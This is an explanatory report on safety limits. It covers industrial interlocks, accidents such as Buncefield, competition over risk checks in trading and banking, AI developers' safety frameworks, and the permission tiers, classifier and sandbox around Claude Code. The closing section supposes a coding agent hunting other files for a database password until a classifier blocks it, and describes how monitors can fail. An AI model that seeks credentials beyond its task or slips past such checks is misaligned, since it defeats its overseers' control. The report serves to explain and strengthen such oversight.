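*Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines the term as the period between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if no safety function acted. For example, if the normal controls fail to stop the flow into a tank when the level reaches 19.52 metres, and the tank would overflow 12 minutes later, the process safety time is 12 minutes.

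PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a trade magazine for refineries, divides the process safety time at the moment the measurement reaches the trip point. In the example, ten of the 12 minutes pass before the trip and two remain afterwards. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) gives a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time, which here is six minutes. A valve that took five minutes to close would satisfy that rule, but the tank would still overflow because the valve would not start to close until only two minutes were left.

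An operator has more to do in the time available than an automatic valve does. He has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and then do it, perhaps by sending a colleague to turn a valve by hand. At a well-run site, he may never have seen the alarm before. The Process Safety Leadership Group advises caution about relying on his response at all if he would need to ask a supervisor first.

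In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises that safety systems in nuclear plants should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes of the plant alerting the operator. The 30 minutes are not an estimate of how long a diagnosis takes. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. Under this rule, designers must provide equipment that can manage without an operator for those 30 minutes, such as a large enough supply of cooling water.

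The association of western European nuclear regulators has a similar rule for reactors, but measures the time from the fault itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site. ONR allows exceptions where the operator has little to diagnose. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

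ONR also allows an operator who sees trouble coming to start a safety system early, but says the design should prevent anyone from switching it off while it is responding correctly to a real demand. Goldman Sachs's automatic blocks lacked that protection.

Other industries give operators limited credit for reducing risk. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, accepts in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that an alarm and an operator together can reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction has to meet the much stricter standard for automatic safety systems. In other guidance, HSE puts the operator's typical failure rate at one in ten demands, and one in a hundred at best. HSE could therefore credit the operator of the example tank, who has 12 minutes of process safety time, with a tenfold risk reduction, but the nuclear rule would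 not normally allow any credit.

### Sensor, logic and valve

The stricter standard is IEC 61511, the international standard for *safety instrumented systems* in the process industries. Such a system has a sensor that measures the level, a logic unit that compares the measurement with the trip point, and a final element, usually a valve, that stops the flow. In a typical design the valve closes by itself if it loses power. The system should share as little as possible with the normal controls, and under UK guidance it should be physically and electrically separate from the gauge that staff use every day.

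Keeping the controls, alarm and trip separate makes an overflow much less likely. Suppose the normal controls fail to stop a fill once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip fails on one demand in 200. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 10 × 10 × 200 = 20,000 years. But if all three protections depend on one gauge, the tank could overflow whenever that gauge sticks during a fill.

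The Process Safety Leadership Group also says that the valve must not reopen automatically after a trip and that nobody should override the system while a tank is filling. If an override is unavoidable at other times, an authorised person has to sign for it, it needs a time limit, and each shift has to tell the next about it.

A trip can itself be dangerous. If a valve closes too quickly while a ship is pumping fuel ashore, the pressure can surge and burst a hose. The designer may have to choose a slower valve, which requires a lower trip point.

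### How often does a safety system fail?

A trip may sit unused for years, so it can break without anyone noticing. Staff find such faults with a *proof test*, in which they simulate a dangerous condition and check that the whole system, from sensor to valve, responds.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that go unnoticed and T the time between tests. At a time t after a test, the chance that the device has broken is about λt, as long as this is small. The average over the whole interval is

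probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

The formula makes sense intuitively, because a fault can arise at any time between two tests and so goes undetected for half the interval on average, which amounts to months.

IEC 61511 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. A SIL 1 function fails on between one in ten and one in 100 demands, and a SIL 2 function on between one in 100 and one in 1,000. If λ is 0.01 a year, or one dangerous fault per century of service, a function tested every year has a probability of failure of 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, which is SIL 2. The same equipment tested every four years has a probability of 0.02, which is only SIL 1. The Process Safety Leadership Group agrees with an industry recommendation that a function that includes an operator's response should not count as SIL 2 or better.

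Shared faults limit how much a second sensor helps. If two sensors fail independently, and either can trigger the trip, the chance that both have failed is about (λT)²/3, or 0.00003 with yearly tests. But damp or a careless technician may disable both. If 2% of faults affect both sensors at once, these add 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. The total is then about 0.00013, roughly three-quarters of it from shared faults. Reducing shared faults, for example by buying the second sensor from a different manufacturer, therefore helps more than adding a third sensor of the same type.

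The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test misses one kind in ten, perhaps because staff press a test button instead of raising the liquid to the sensor. The missed faults can then accumulate for as long as the device stays in service. Over 20 years, the average probability of failure is

0.9 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 20/2 = 0.0145

This is nearly three times the figure for a perfect test, and it lowers the device to SIL 1. Testing monthly instead of yearly would reduce the first term almost to nothing, but the second would stay at 0.01.

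### Buncefield and the missing padlock

The worst failure occurs when a test leaves the device switched off. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in the UK, describes what happened at a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005.

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on a Saturday. At 03:05 on Sunday the gauge stuck, so the control room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all took their readings from the gauge, so none sounded. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly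 because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet so early on a Sunday.

The tank overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. That would have been ample time even under the nuclear rule, but the time under that rule starts when an operator learns of the fault, and nothing alerted the staff.

Tank 912 also had a separate high-level switch that should have closed the incoming valves. To test it, a technician raised a lever, which simulated a full tank. Afterwards the lever had to be returned to horizontal, and a padlock was supposed to hold it there. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a lower position that disabled the switch. That position was useful only on tanks where the switch detected low levels.

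The manufacturer had not explained this to the contractor that installed the switch. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. The switch was tested periodically, but each test could leave it disabled. More frequent tests would have lowered the calculated probability of failure, λT/2, but would not have helped. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

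The depot had plenty of warning about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in just over three months, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not record every failure, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. If one in ten of these failures had come near the end of a fill and gone unnoticed, the switch would have been needed about five times a year. Even a working switch, with a 0.005 probability of failing each time it was needed, would have let the tank overflow about once in 40 years, far too often for an accident on this scale.

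Supervisors had also come to rely on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, so when no alarm sounded, the tank seemed to have room. Because the depot was short of space, they sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm and occasionally the "high-high" one. They could not easily predict when a tank would fill, because they did not control the pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. At the higher rate, a five-minute margin would shrink to about three minutes.

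Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level stayed still while fuel was flowing in, a simple check that could have exposed the fault. Like the comparison of orders that the SEC suggested to Knight Capital, this check detects a contradiction between two measurements, so it can work even when nobody has foreseen the fault.

The control room screen also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it to the valves, and several supervisors did not know this. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, auditors who visited the site checked whether safety systems were in place but not whether they worked or whether staff used them. Merrill Lynch's reviewers made much the same mistake with the firm's trading limits.

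### The air hose at Illiopolis

The interlock at Buncefield was out of action before anyone needed it, but at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, an operator overrode a working interlock. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, reconstructed the most likely course of events from physical evidence and survivors' testimony (CSB 2007).

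On 23 April 2004, an operator was washing out an empty reactor. He went downstairs to drain it, turned towards the wrong group of reactors and tried to open the bottom valve of one that was full of vinyl chloride under pressure. An interlock held the valve shut because of the pressure. The operator presumably thought he was at the reactor he had been washing and that its valve had jammed. He used an air hose to force the valve open, a procedure meant only for emergencies. The vinyl chloride escaped and exploded, killing five workers and seriously injuring three.

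The closed valve was good evidence that he was at the wrong reactor, but he had no easy way to check. The lower floor had no gauges or lights to show which reactors were running, and the operators there had no radios or intercoms to reach their colleagues upstairs. A pressure display next to the valve might have stopped him. CSB also found that locks on the override could have prevented the accident.

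The company had seen the danger before. In 2003, an operator at its plant in Louisiana opened the valve on the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. In February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis bypassed one of the interlocks and caused another large release. The company reviewed the problem and correctly decided that the interlocks needed more protection, but the explosion came two months after the Illiopolis release, before the company had made the change.

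People also bypass interlocks deliberately to keep a plant running. In August 2008, a vessel that treated pesticide residue exploded at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that staff had bypassed critical safety devices while restarting the unit after a long shutdown. Control room staff had sent two employees to find out why the pressure was rising, and both died. One of the bypassed interlocks was meant to stop workers from adding a reactive chemical too early. ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, reports that staff had also bypassed it during earlier operations, with managers' knowledge. According to *When Workarounds Backfire*, they did so to make up for a heater that was too small.

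A larger heater would have removed the reason for the bypass. This suggests that a plant should record every override and treat repeated ones as a sign that the equipment or the limit is wrong. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), about a 2018 accident in Texas, again lists the disabling of safety interlocks among its safety issues.

### A learned controller inside the envelope

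Interlocks do not depend on how the normal controls reach their decisions, so they can keep a plant within safe limits even when nobody fully understands its controller. One example is a *learned controller*, a program that uses data to learn how to run a process, often with a neural network. It may save energy or raise output, but engineers cannot test what it would do in every condition.

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, makes such tests less important. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller normally runs the process. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the process safe if the complex one took the worst possible action before the next check. If not, the simple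 controller takes over immediately.

Suppose a learned controller adjusts the flow into the 20-metre tank to match the lorries that are collecting fuel. The trusted controller only knows how to close the valve. Let h be the current level, r the fastest possible rise, c the time between checks and s the time the trusted controller needs to stop the flow. The monitor switches when

h + r × (c + s) ≥ 20 metres

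If the level rises 0.04 metres a minute, an automatic system that checks it every minute and takes two minutes to stop the rise must switch at 19.88 metres to keep the level from passing 20 metres. If the system checks only every five minutes, it must switch at 19.72 metres.

This condition does not include the learned controller's behaviour, so engineers have to verify the monitor, the valve and the fastest possible rise, all much simpler than a neural network. Unlike a trip, Simplex may be able to keep the process running under the trusted controller, though less efficiently, until the complex one can safely take over again. But the condition relies on h, so if the gauge stuck at 19 metres, as at Buncefield, the monitor would never switch to the trusted controller.

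Google's data centres provide an early example of a learned controller within set limits. In 2016, its AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and people decided whether to use them. By 2018, the system was controlling the equipment directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient one that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the action against limits that the operators had set. Operators could take back control at any time, returning the equipment to ordinary rule-based control. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. It had kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some possible savings for a wider safety margin.

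Chemical plants have since started using learned controllers. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that one had run a distillation column for 35 days. In 2025, Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco reported using several at once at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

A learned controller can make an accident more likely even when its interlock is as reliable as before. Running close to a limit is often profitable, since a fuller tank holds more to sell, so a controller that maximises profit may reach the trip point more often. The rate of accidents is

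accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If the trip fails on one demand in 200 and a demand occurs every ten years, there will be one accident in 2,000 years. If the new controller causes a demand every year, there will be one in 200 years. The owner can count trips and near-trips after installing the controller, and tighten the controller's limits if they become more frequent.

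### What an envelope depends on

Engineers can set safe limits for a fuel tank because one measurable quantity, the level, shows how close it is to overflowing. Other dangers are harder to measure. Gas detectors could in principle reveal that a tank has already overflowed, but the Process Safety Leadership Group notes that they have not been very reliable in the past, partly because the vapour never reaches a detector that is in the wrong place.

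The engineers also know that the level cannot rise faster than the fuel flows in, so a trip at 19.92 metres always leaves at least two minutes. Chemical reactions can be less predictable. In November 2024, a reactor exploded at a Givaudan food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. Safety+Health's *Fatal blast leads to call for better awareness of equipment limitations* reports the CSB's finding that the company had not fully understood how some of its ingredients could react. The reactor had a pressure-relief system, but according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026), it was not designed for that kind of reaction. Regular tests could not have shown that the system was too weak for a reaction nobody had considered, because they check only that it works as designed.

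Finally, the interlock needs a safe state to move to. Once the valve closes, the petrol can sit in the tank for weeks while people find the fault. A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling for a long time, but engineers know in advance what condition the reactor has to reach and what equipment will keep it there. A trading firm that uses its kill switch may still hold billions of dollars of unwanted shares, and an AI agent halfway through an open-ended task may have no safe state that anyone could have specified beforehand.

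## Do limits survive when rivals compete on speed?

A trading firm whose orders arrive slightly later than a rival's can lose the whole trade, whereas a fuel depot that fills its tanks slightly more slowly than a rival loses only a little income. Every check that the trading firm's software runs on an order takes time, so the firm has a reason to run fewer checks. If the firm set its own limits, called *firm-chosen limits*, it can also loosen them by itself. A regulator, an exchange or a binding agreement can instead impose a *collective limit* on all competitors, so that no single firm can escape it to gain an advantage.

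### A race for one trade

Suppose two firms see the same trading opportunity, worth 10. The faster firm gets all of it, and if they tie, they split it. Each firm can keep its pre-trade checks or drop them. Dropping them makes a firm faster but costs it an expected 3 in losses from accidents. The table shows one firm's payoffs.

| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its checks | 5 | 0 |
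| Firm drops its checks | 7 | 2 |

The firm earns more by dropping its checks, whether the rival keeps its own (7 instead of 5) or drops them (2 instead of 0). The rival faces the same choice, so both firms drop their checks and neither gains a lead. They earn 2 each, but would have earned 5 each if both had kept their checks.

Let c be the expected cost of accidents to a firm that drops its checks. Dropping them pays if 10 − c > 5 when the rival keeps its checks, or if 5 − c > 0 when the rival drops them too. Both conditions reduce to c < 5, so a firm keeps its limit on its own only if its expected accident costs would be more than half the value of the trade.

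The firm leaves harm to other people out of this calculation. If an accident costs the firm 3 and other investors 20, the firm still drops its checks. A firm with few assets is especially likely to drop them, since it cannot lose more than it owns.

A regulator can change the outcome by making it more expensive to drop the checks. The expected penalty has to exceed 2 to bring the total cost above 5. If inspectors catch one lapse in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, which is twice the value of the trade. Or the exchange can run the checks itself on everyone's orders. Neither firm can then drop them, and both earn 5.

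Two firms that compete every day might manage without a regulator. Suppose each keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A firm that lapses first gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. If each round matters δ times as much as the one before, keeping the checks pays when

3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4

Firms that meet thousands of times a day should easily satisfy this condition. But each firm also has to know whether the other has dropped its checks, which is hard because those checks run on the other's private computers.

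Adding firms increases the temptation to drop checks. If ten firms tie, each earns 1, so a firm that drops its checks alone raises its payoff from 1 to 7. But not all ten will do it, because three firms without checks would earn 10/3 − 3, or about 0.33 each, and a fourth would leave all four with a loss. Three firms will probably take all the trades, while the seven that keep their limits get none.

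### When brokers sold unfiltered access

Before the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010, some brokers let customers' orders reach an exchange unchecked, which traders called "naked" or unfiltered access. When it adopted the rule, the SEC cited an estimate that this access accounted for 38% of the daily volume of US share trading.

Customers wanted to trade without brokers' checks because the checks slowed their orders, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). A broker that checked each order therefore offered a slower service. These customers also rented space for their servers beside the exchange's own computers, since every 100 miles of distance added about a thousandth of a second.

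Some brokers refused to offer unfiltered access because they thought it too risky. The SEC warned that without a rule, competition could force them to offer it anyway, but it banned the practice before anyone could test that forecast. The market might instead have settled into a stable split, as in the ten-firm example, with cautious brokers serving customers who didn't need the extra speed, but a large part of daily trading would still have gone unchecked.

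Trading accidents were already happening in 2008. On 30 September, mistaken orders from a single firm briefly drove Google's share price down by 93%. In February, a rogue trader at the futures broker MF Global lost the firm $141.5 million. The Chicago Fed reports that MF Global had removed trade limits from its system to speed up trading. The firm bore the loss itself, so it either underestimated the cost of an accident or thought the extra speed was worth the risk.

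Another firm in the same account, a US trading company, had much less to lose. In 2003, it became insolvent 16 seconds after an employee switched on an algorithm that he or she had nothing to do with. The firm took 47 minutes to notice that it was insolvent. Any further losses would have fallen on others, including the bank that guaranteed its trades.

The SEC argued that banning unfiltered access would make competition between brokers fairer, since a broker could no longer win customers by offering to skip the checks.

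### Fewer checks on the fastest strategies

Because brokers choose their own thresholds under the rule, firms can still compete on how many checks they run and how long these take. The Chicago Fed found signs of this in its 2012 interviews. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems said they applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies to save time. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order, which gave them a reason to make the checks less strict. Others ran no checks of their own and relied on the exchange's, which did not always stop a mistaken order before it traded.

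The interviews don't show that these firms were breaking the law. The interviewees included participants in futures markets, which the SEC's rule does not cover, and a firm might reasonably run fewer checks on a strategy that places only small orders. But the firms gave speed as their reason, and the fastest strategies need checks the most.

Checks at the exchange avoid this problem because they delay every participant on that exchange equally, so removing them would give no firm an advantage over its rivals there. However, exchanges differ in how many checks they run and how long the checks take, and they compete for orders too. An exchange that adds a slow check may lose business to one that doesn't. A collective limit therefore has to cover everyone who competes for the same trades, which may mean every exchange in a country or beyond.

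Participants at every level of the market told the Chicago Fed that they wanted regulators to define good practice and monitor compliance. This fits the game, in which a firm earns 2 when every firm drops its checks and 5 when every firm keeps them. Such a firm would benefit from a rule that binds its rivals as well as itself.

### How Credit Suisse loosened its limits for Archegos

Competition can also loosen risk limits when rivals aren't competing on speed. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's board commissioned from a law firm, describes how the bank lost about $5.5 billion on one client.

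Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos when the shares rose and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank required a deposit, called margin, in case the shares fell sharply and Archegos could not pay. On a $100 million position, a 20% margin covers the first $20 million of losses, while a 7.5% margin covers only the first $7.5 million.

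Archegos's swap margins at Credit Suisse averaged about 20% until 2019. Archegos then asked for a large reduction, arguing that another bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The cut was not obviously reckless at the time, because Archegos's bets on falling prices roughly balanced its bets on rising ones, and Credit Suisse's tests showed that the total margin was almost three times the bank's exposure in a severe crash. The bank also kept the right to demand more margin.

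In 2020, Archegos switched to betting mostly on rising prices, but its margin stayed low. The margin on each swap was also a fixed dollar amount, so it covered a smaller share of the position as the shares rose in value. By September, the margin on Archegos's swaps averaged 5.9%.

The bank's limits revealed the danger. One capped *potential exposure*, an estimate of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted, excluding the most extreme cases. Another capped the estimated loss in a chosen crisis scenario.

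| Date in 2020 | Measure | Archegos | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Potential exposure | over $200m | $20m |
| 22 July | Loss in a severe crash | $828m | $250m |
| August | Potential exposure | almost $530m | $20m |
| 1 September | Loss in a "bad week" | almost $500m | $250m |

These limits were soft in practice. Archegos appeared on lists of clients that had exceeded them, but the bank kept trading with it. The last row uses a different scenario because the business side had persuaded risk managers to replace the severe crash with a milder one, but Archegos still exceeded the limit. In early 2021, the bank raised the limit on potential exposure to $50 million and the scenario limit to $500 million, although it had just lowered its credit rating for Archegos. The PRA found that one of the bank's UK companies had temporarily allowed a scenario loss of $900 million for this client, only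 $100 million less than it allowed for top-rated clearing houses and important governments.

Fear of losing the client repeatedly influenced the bank's decisions. Risk staff wrote that a sudden increase in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". When they suggested asking for another $1 billion in February 2021, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already held there. Its contract allowed it to raise the margin at three days' notice, but the PRA found that it never did so without the client's agreement.

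Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion in gains. The following week, several of Archegos's largest holdings fell, and it defaulted on 26 March. Its banks lost about $10 billion in total, more than half of it at Credit Suisse.

The firms in the trading game know what their rival will gain by dropping its checks. Credit Suisse, however, had to rely partly on what its client Archegos said about other banks, and Archegos benefited from low margins. Archegos later described Credit Suisse's terms as "pretty good" compared with those of its other banks. According to the PRA, it should have been obvious by February 2021 that Credit Suisse was offering better terms than its competitors. The bank was afraid to tighten its limits, though it could probably have done so and still matched the market.

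Competition was one of several causes. Credit Suisse also blamed inexperienced staff, managers with too many responsibilities and data that reached risk committees four to six weeks late. Staff had come to distrust the potential exposure figures after the bank changed how it calculated them. But none of this explains why people who saw the danger asked only for what they thought the client would accept. A minimum margin that applied to every bank would have made those conversations easier, because Archegos could not have escaped it by changing banks.

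A firm may loosen a limit without pressure from a rival. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives as its London traders, including one nicknamed the "London Whale" for the size of his positions, defended a losing bet. A US Senate subcommittee reported the next year that the unit responsible had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. In January 2012, the bank had adopted a new risk model that halved the unit's measured risk, which ended one of the breaches without reducing the positions. A regulator's limit can help here too, provided that the firm does not decide how to measure the risk.

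### What a collective limit can cost

The SEC estimated that its rule would cost 1,375 brokers $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to maintain, with maintenance costing each broker about $82,000 a year. Several brokers thought this was far too low and expected to spend $1 million a year or more. The SEC replied that most brokers already had suitable controls and would need only small changes. On the SEC's figures, the rule pays for itself if it prevents one loss the size of Knight Capital's every four years. If every broker had to spend $1 million a year, the rule would need to prevent three such losses a year.

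Such costs weigh more heavily on small firms. Some brokers predicted that the rule would drive small competitors out of the market, leaving customers with less choice. The SEC conceded that this could happen and that slower orders could make it harder to find someone to trade with, but decided that preventing unchecked trading was worth these risks.

The trading game understates what is lost by slowing everyone down, because in the game someone always gets the 10. Real customers may benefit from speed. The Chicago Fed cited evidence that high-speed trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading cheaper for ordinary investors. A check that adds a few millionths of a second would probably not remove much of that benefit, but requiring a person to approve each order would.

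A regulator can also impose the wrong limit on every firm. Suppose accidents cost a firm only 0.5 per trade, while the required check costs 1 to run. Both firms would earn 4.5 without the check and 4 with it. If the check were optional, some firms would drop it and others could learn from what happened to them, but a universal rule removes that comparison. It can also create a shared weakness. If every broker relies on one check at the exchange, nothing else will stop a bad order that the check misses. The Chicago Fed's researchers therefore wanted each firm to keep its own controls as well.

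The Chicago Fed warned that restricting high-speed trading in one jurisdiction might only drive firms to another with weaker controls. In the game, if a rule binds just one of the two firms, that firm earns 0 and its rival earns 7. Without the rule, the bound firm would have earned 2, so it has a strong reason to relocate or lobby for repeal. The rule still halves the number of firms trading without checks, but only if the bound firm stays.

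The firms that a limit is meant to restrain may influence it. In 2012, some high-speed trading firms owned parts of the exchanges on which they traded. The Chicago Fed asked whether these firms might use their influence to favour speed over safety or, knowing the dangers, push for stricter checks, but it did not settle the question.

A collective minimum, like the federal position limits that exchanges may tighten but not loosen, meets some of these objections. A firm that thinks the minimum is too lax can set stricter limits, though this puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Competition may still push most firms down to the minimum, but no further, so the regulator has to set a minimum that would be acceptable even if no firm exceeded it.

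### AI developers' limits and their rivals

Developers of the most capable AI systems compete to release better models sooner, on a timescale of weeks or months instead of fractions of a second. Many have published safety frameworks that describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what safeguards a model needs. Developers initially chose these limits themselves, and some frameworks refer openly to what rivals do.

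OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

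The clause resembles the strategy of keeping checks only as long as a rival does. It could discourage a rival from releasing an unsafe model, because the rival's advantage would not last, but only if the rival expected OpenAI to follow and cared about later rounds of competition. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards could fall, since two developers bound by it could not take turns loosening their safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and a developer without such a clause has no similar restraint.

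Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The pledge was designed as a hard limit, but only Anthropic could enforce it. Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version replaced the pledge with more flexible responses.

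The company's explanation closely matches the game's logic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

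The argument is that a developer that pauses alone loses its position (the payoff of 0 in the table) and that its pause would not make the world safer. The second claim is harder to establish. In the trading game, a firm that keeps its checks alone still prevents its own accidents, even though its rival has some. Anthropic answers that a responsible developer that falls behind can no longer do the safety research that benefits everyone. If that research greatly reduces the danger from other companies' models, continuing may be the safer choice. Otherwise, a pause would remove one source of risk, though the company would lose its position. No one has measured either effect well enough to show which choice is safer, and every developer can make the same argument about itself.

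In his commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from AI companies were worthless. That goes too far, because a company can keep a promise that requires little sacrifice, or one that customers and staff would punish it for breaking. But a promise to stop is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic gave up its pledge before having to act on it in those conditions.

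Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow down without some involvement from regulators. They have an interest in this view because it excuses them from slowing down alone. Their view also matches what the game predicts for any firm whose own accident costs are below the threshold.

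Some of these limits have since come to apply across companies. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework remains in place and sometimes goes beyond the law. The company can still use its competitor clause to loosen its voluntary commitments, but a rival's behaviour does not release it from its legal duties.

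The companies know the most about their systems, so laws built on their own frameworks can draw on that knowledge. Such laws also risk regulatory capture, because a company that expects its voluntary practices to become law has a reason to promise less, or to promise what is easier for it than for its competitors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of them:

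- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

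Firms in a repeated game need reliable information about whether a rival has kept its checks, and the outside auditor could supply it. But under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board, so competitors will learn little from the findings unless the companies publish or share them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene the board committee. As of 6 December, none of these deadlines had passed, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing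 their work.

Six competitors made the same promises together in the accord. Each company still uses its own internal standards, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. Other companies, including every Chinese developer, did not sign. The accord creates no legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

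In the trading game, a promise changes a firm's choice only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 2. A company that missed a deadline or ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment, a quarrel with the White House and perhaps a stricter law later, since the accord says its measures might eventually belong in legislation. These risks may be enough to make companies hire auditors, which is cheap for firms of their size. It is much less certain that they would make a company delay a valuable model because an auditor found its controls inadequate.

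## What limits and records do AI agents work under today?

The White House accord leaves the details of control to the companies that signed it. Most limits on AI agents today are settings in the products that run them. Agents that write software and agents that spend money both come with such settings, many of which work much like a broker's pre-trade controls or a plant's interlocks.

### A coding agent fixes an order form

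Suppose the wholesaler's web developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in the company's online order form. The agent acts by making *tool calls*, which are requests to read a file, run a command or contact a website. Software around the agent allows or blocks each call.

In manual mode, a person makes most of those decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, records that Claude Code must ask before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, software decides instead, using three tiers that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

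The agent first reads the code for the order form. Reading changes nothing, so it is on a fixed list of permitted actions. Next, the agent edits two files in the project folder. These edits also go ahead unchecked, because the developer can review them later with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. Then the agent tries to run a test program. A command could do almost anything, so it goes to the third tier, a *classifier*, which is a separate AI model that compares the command with the developer's request and with more than twenty rules about what to block.

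If the test needs a database password and the agent starts searching other files for one, the classifier should block the search, because any password it finds may belong to a different task. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. When the fix is ready, the agent can upload it to its own working copy of the project, but the default rules stop it from changing the main version directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode goes back to asking the developer. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends.

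Isolation adds a limit that doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement. Claude Code has an optional *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where commands can write only to the project folder and reach only approved websites. If the classifier wrongly allowed a command that collected customer data, the sandbox could still stop the data from leaving. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, disables network access by default (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Shall We Approve?*, 2026).

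Developers often download projects that strangers wrote, and a project can include its own settings file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), such a file cannot turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. The SEC's requirement that brokers keep exclusive control of their limits has a similar purpose.

### A payment agent buys a shirt

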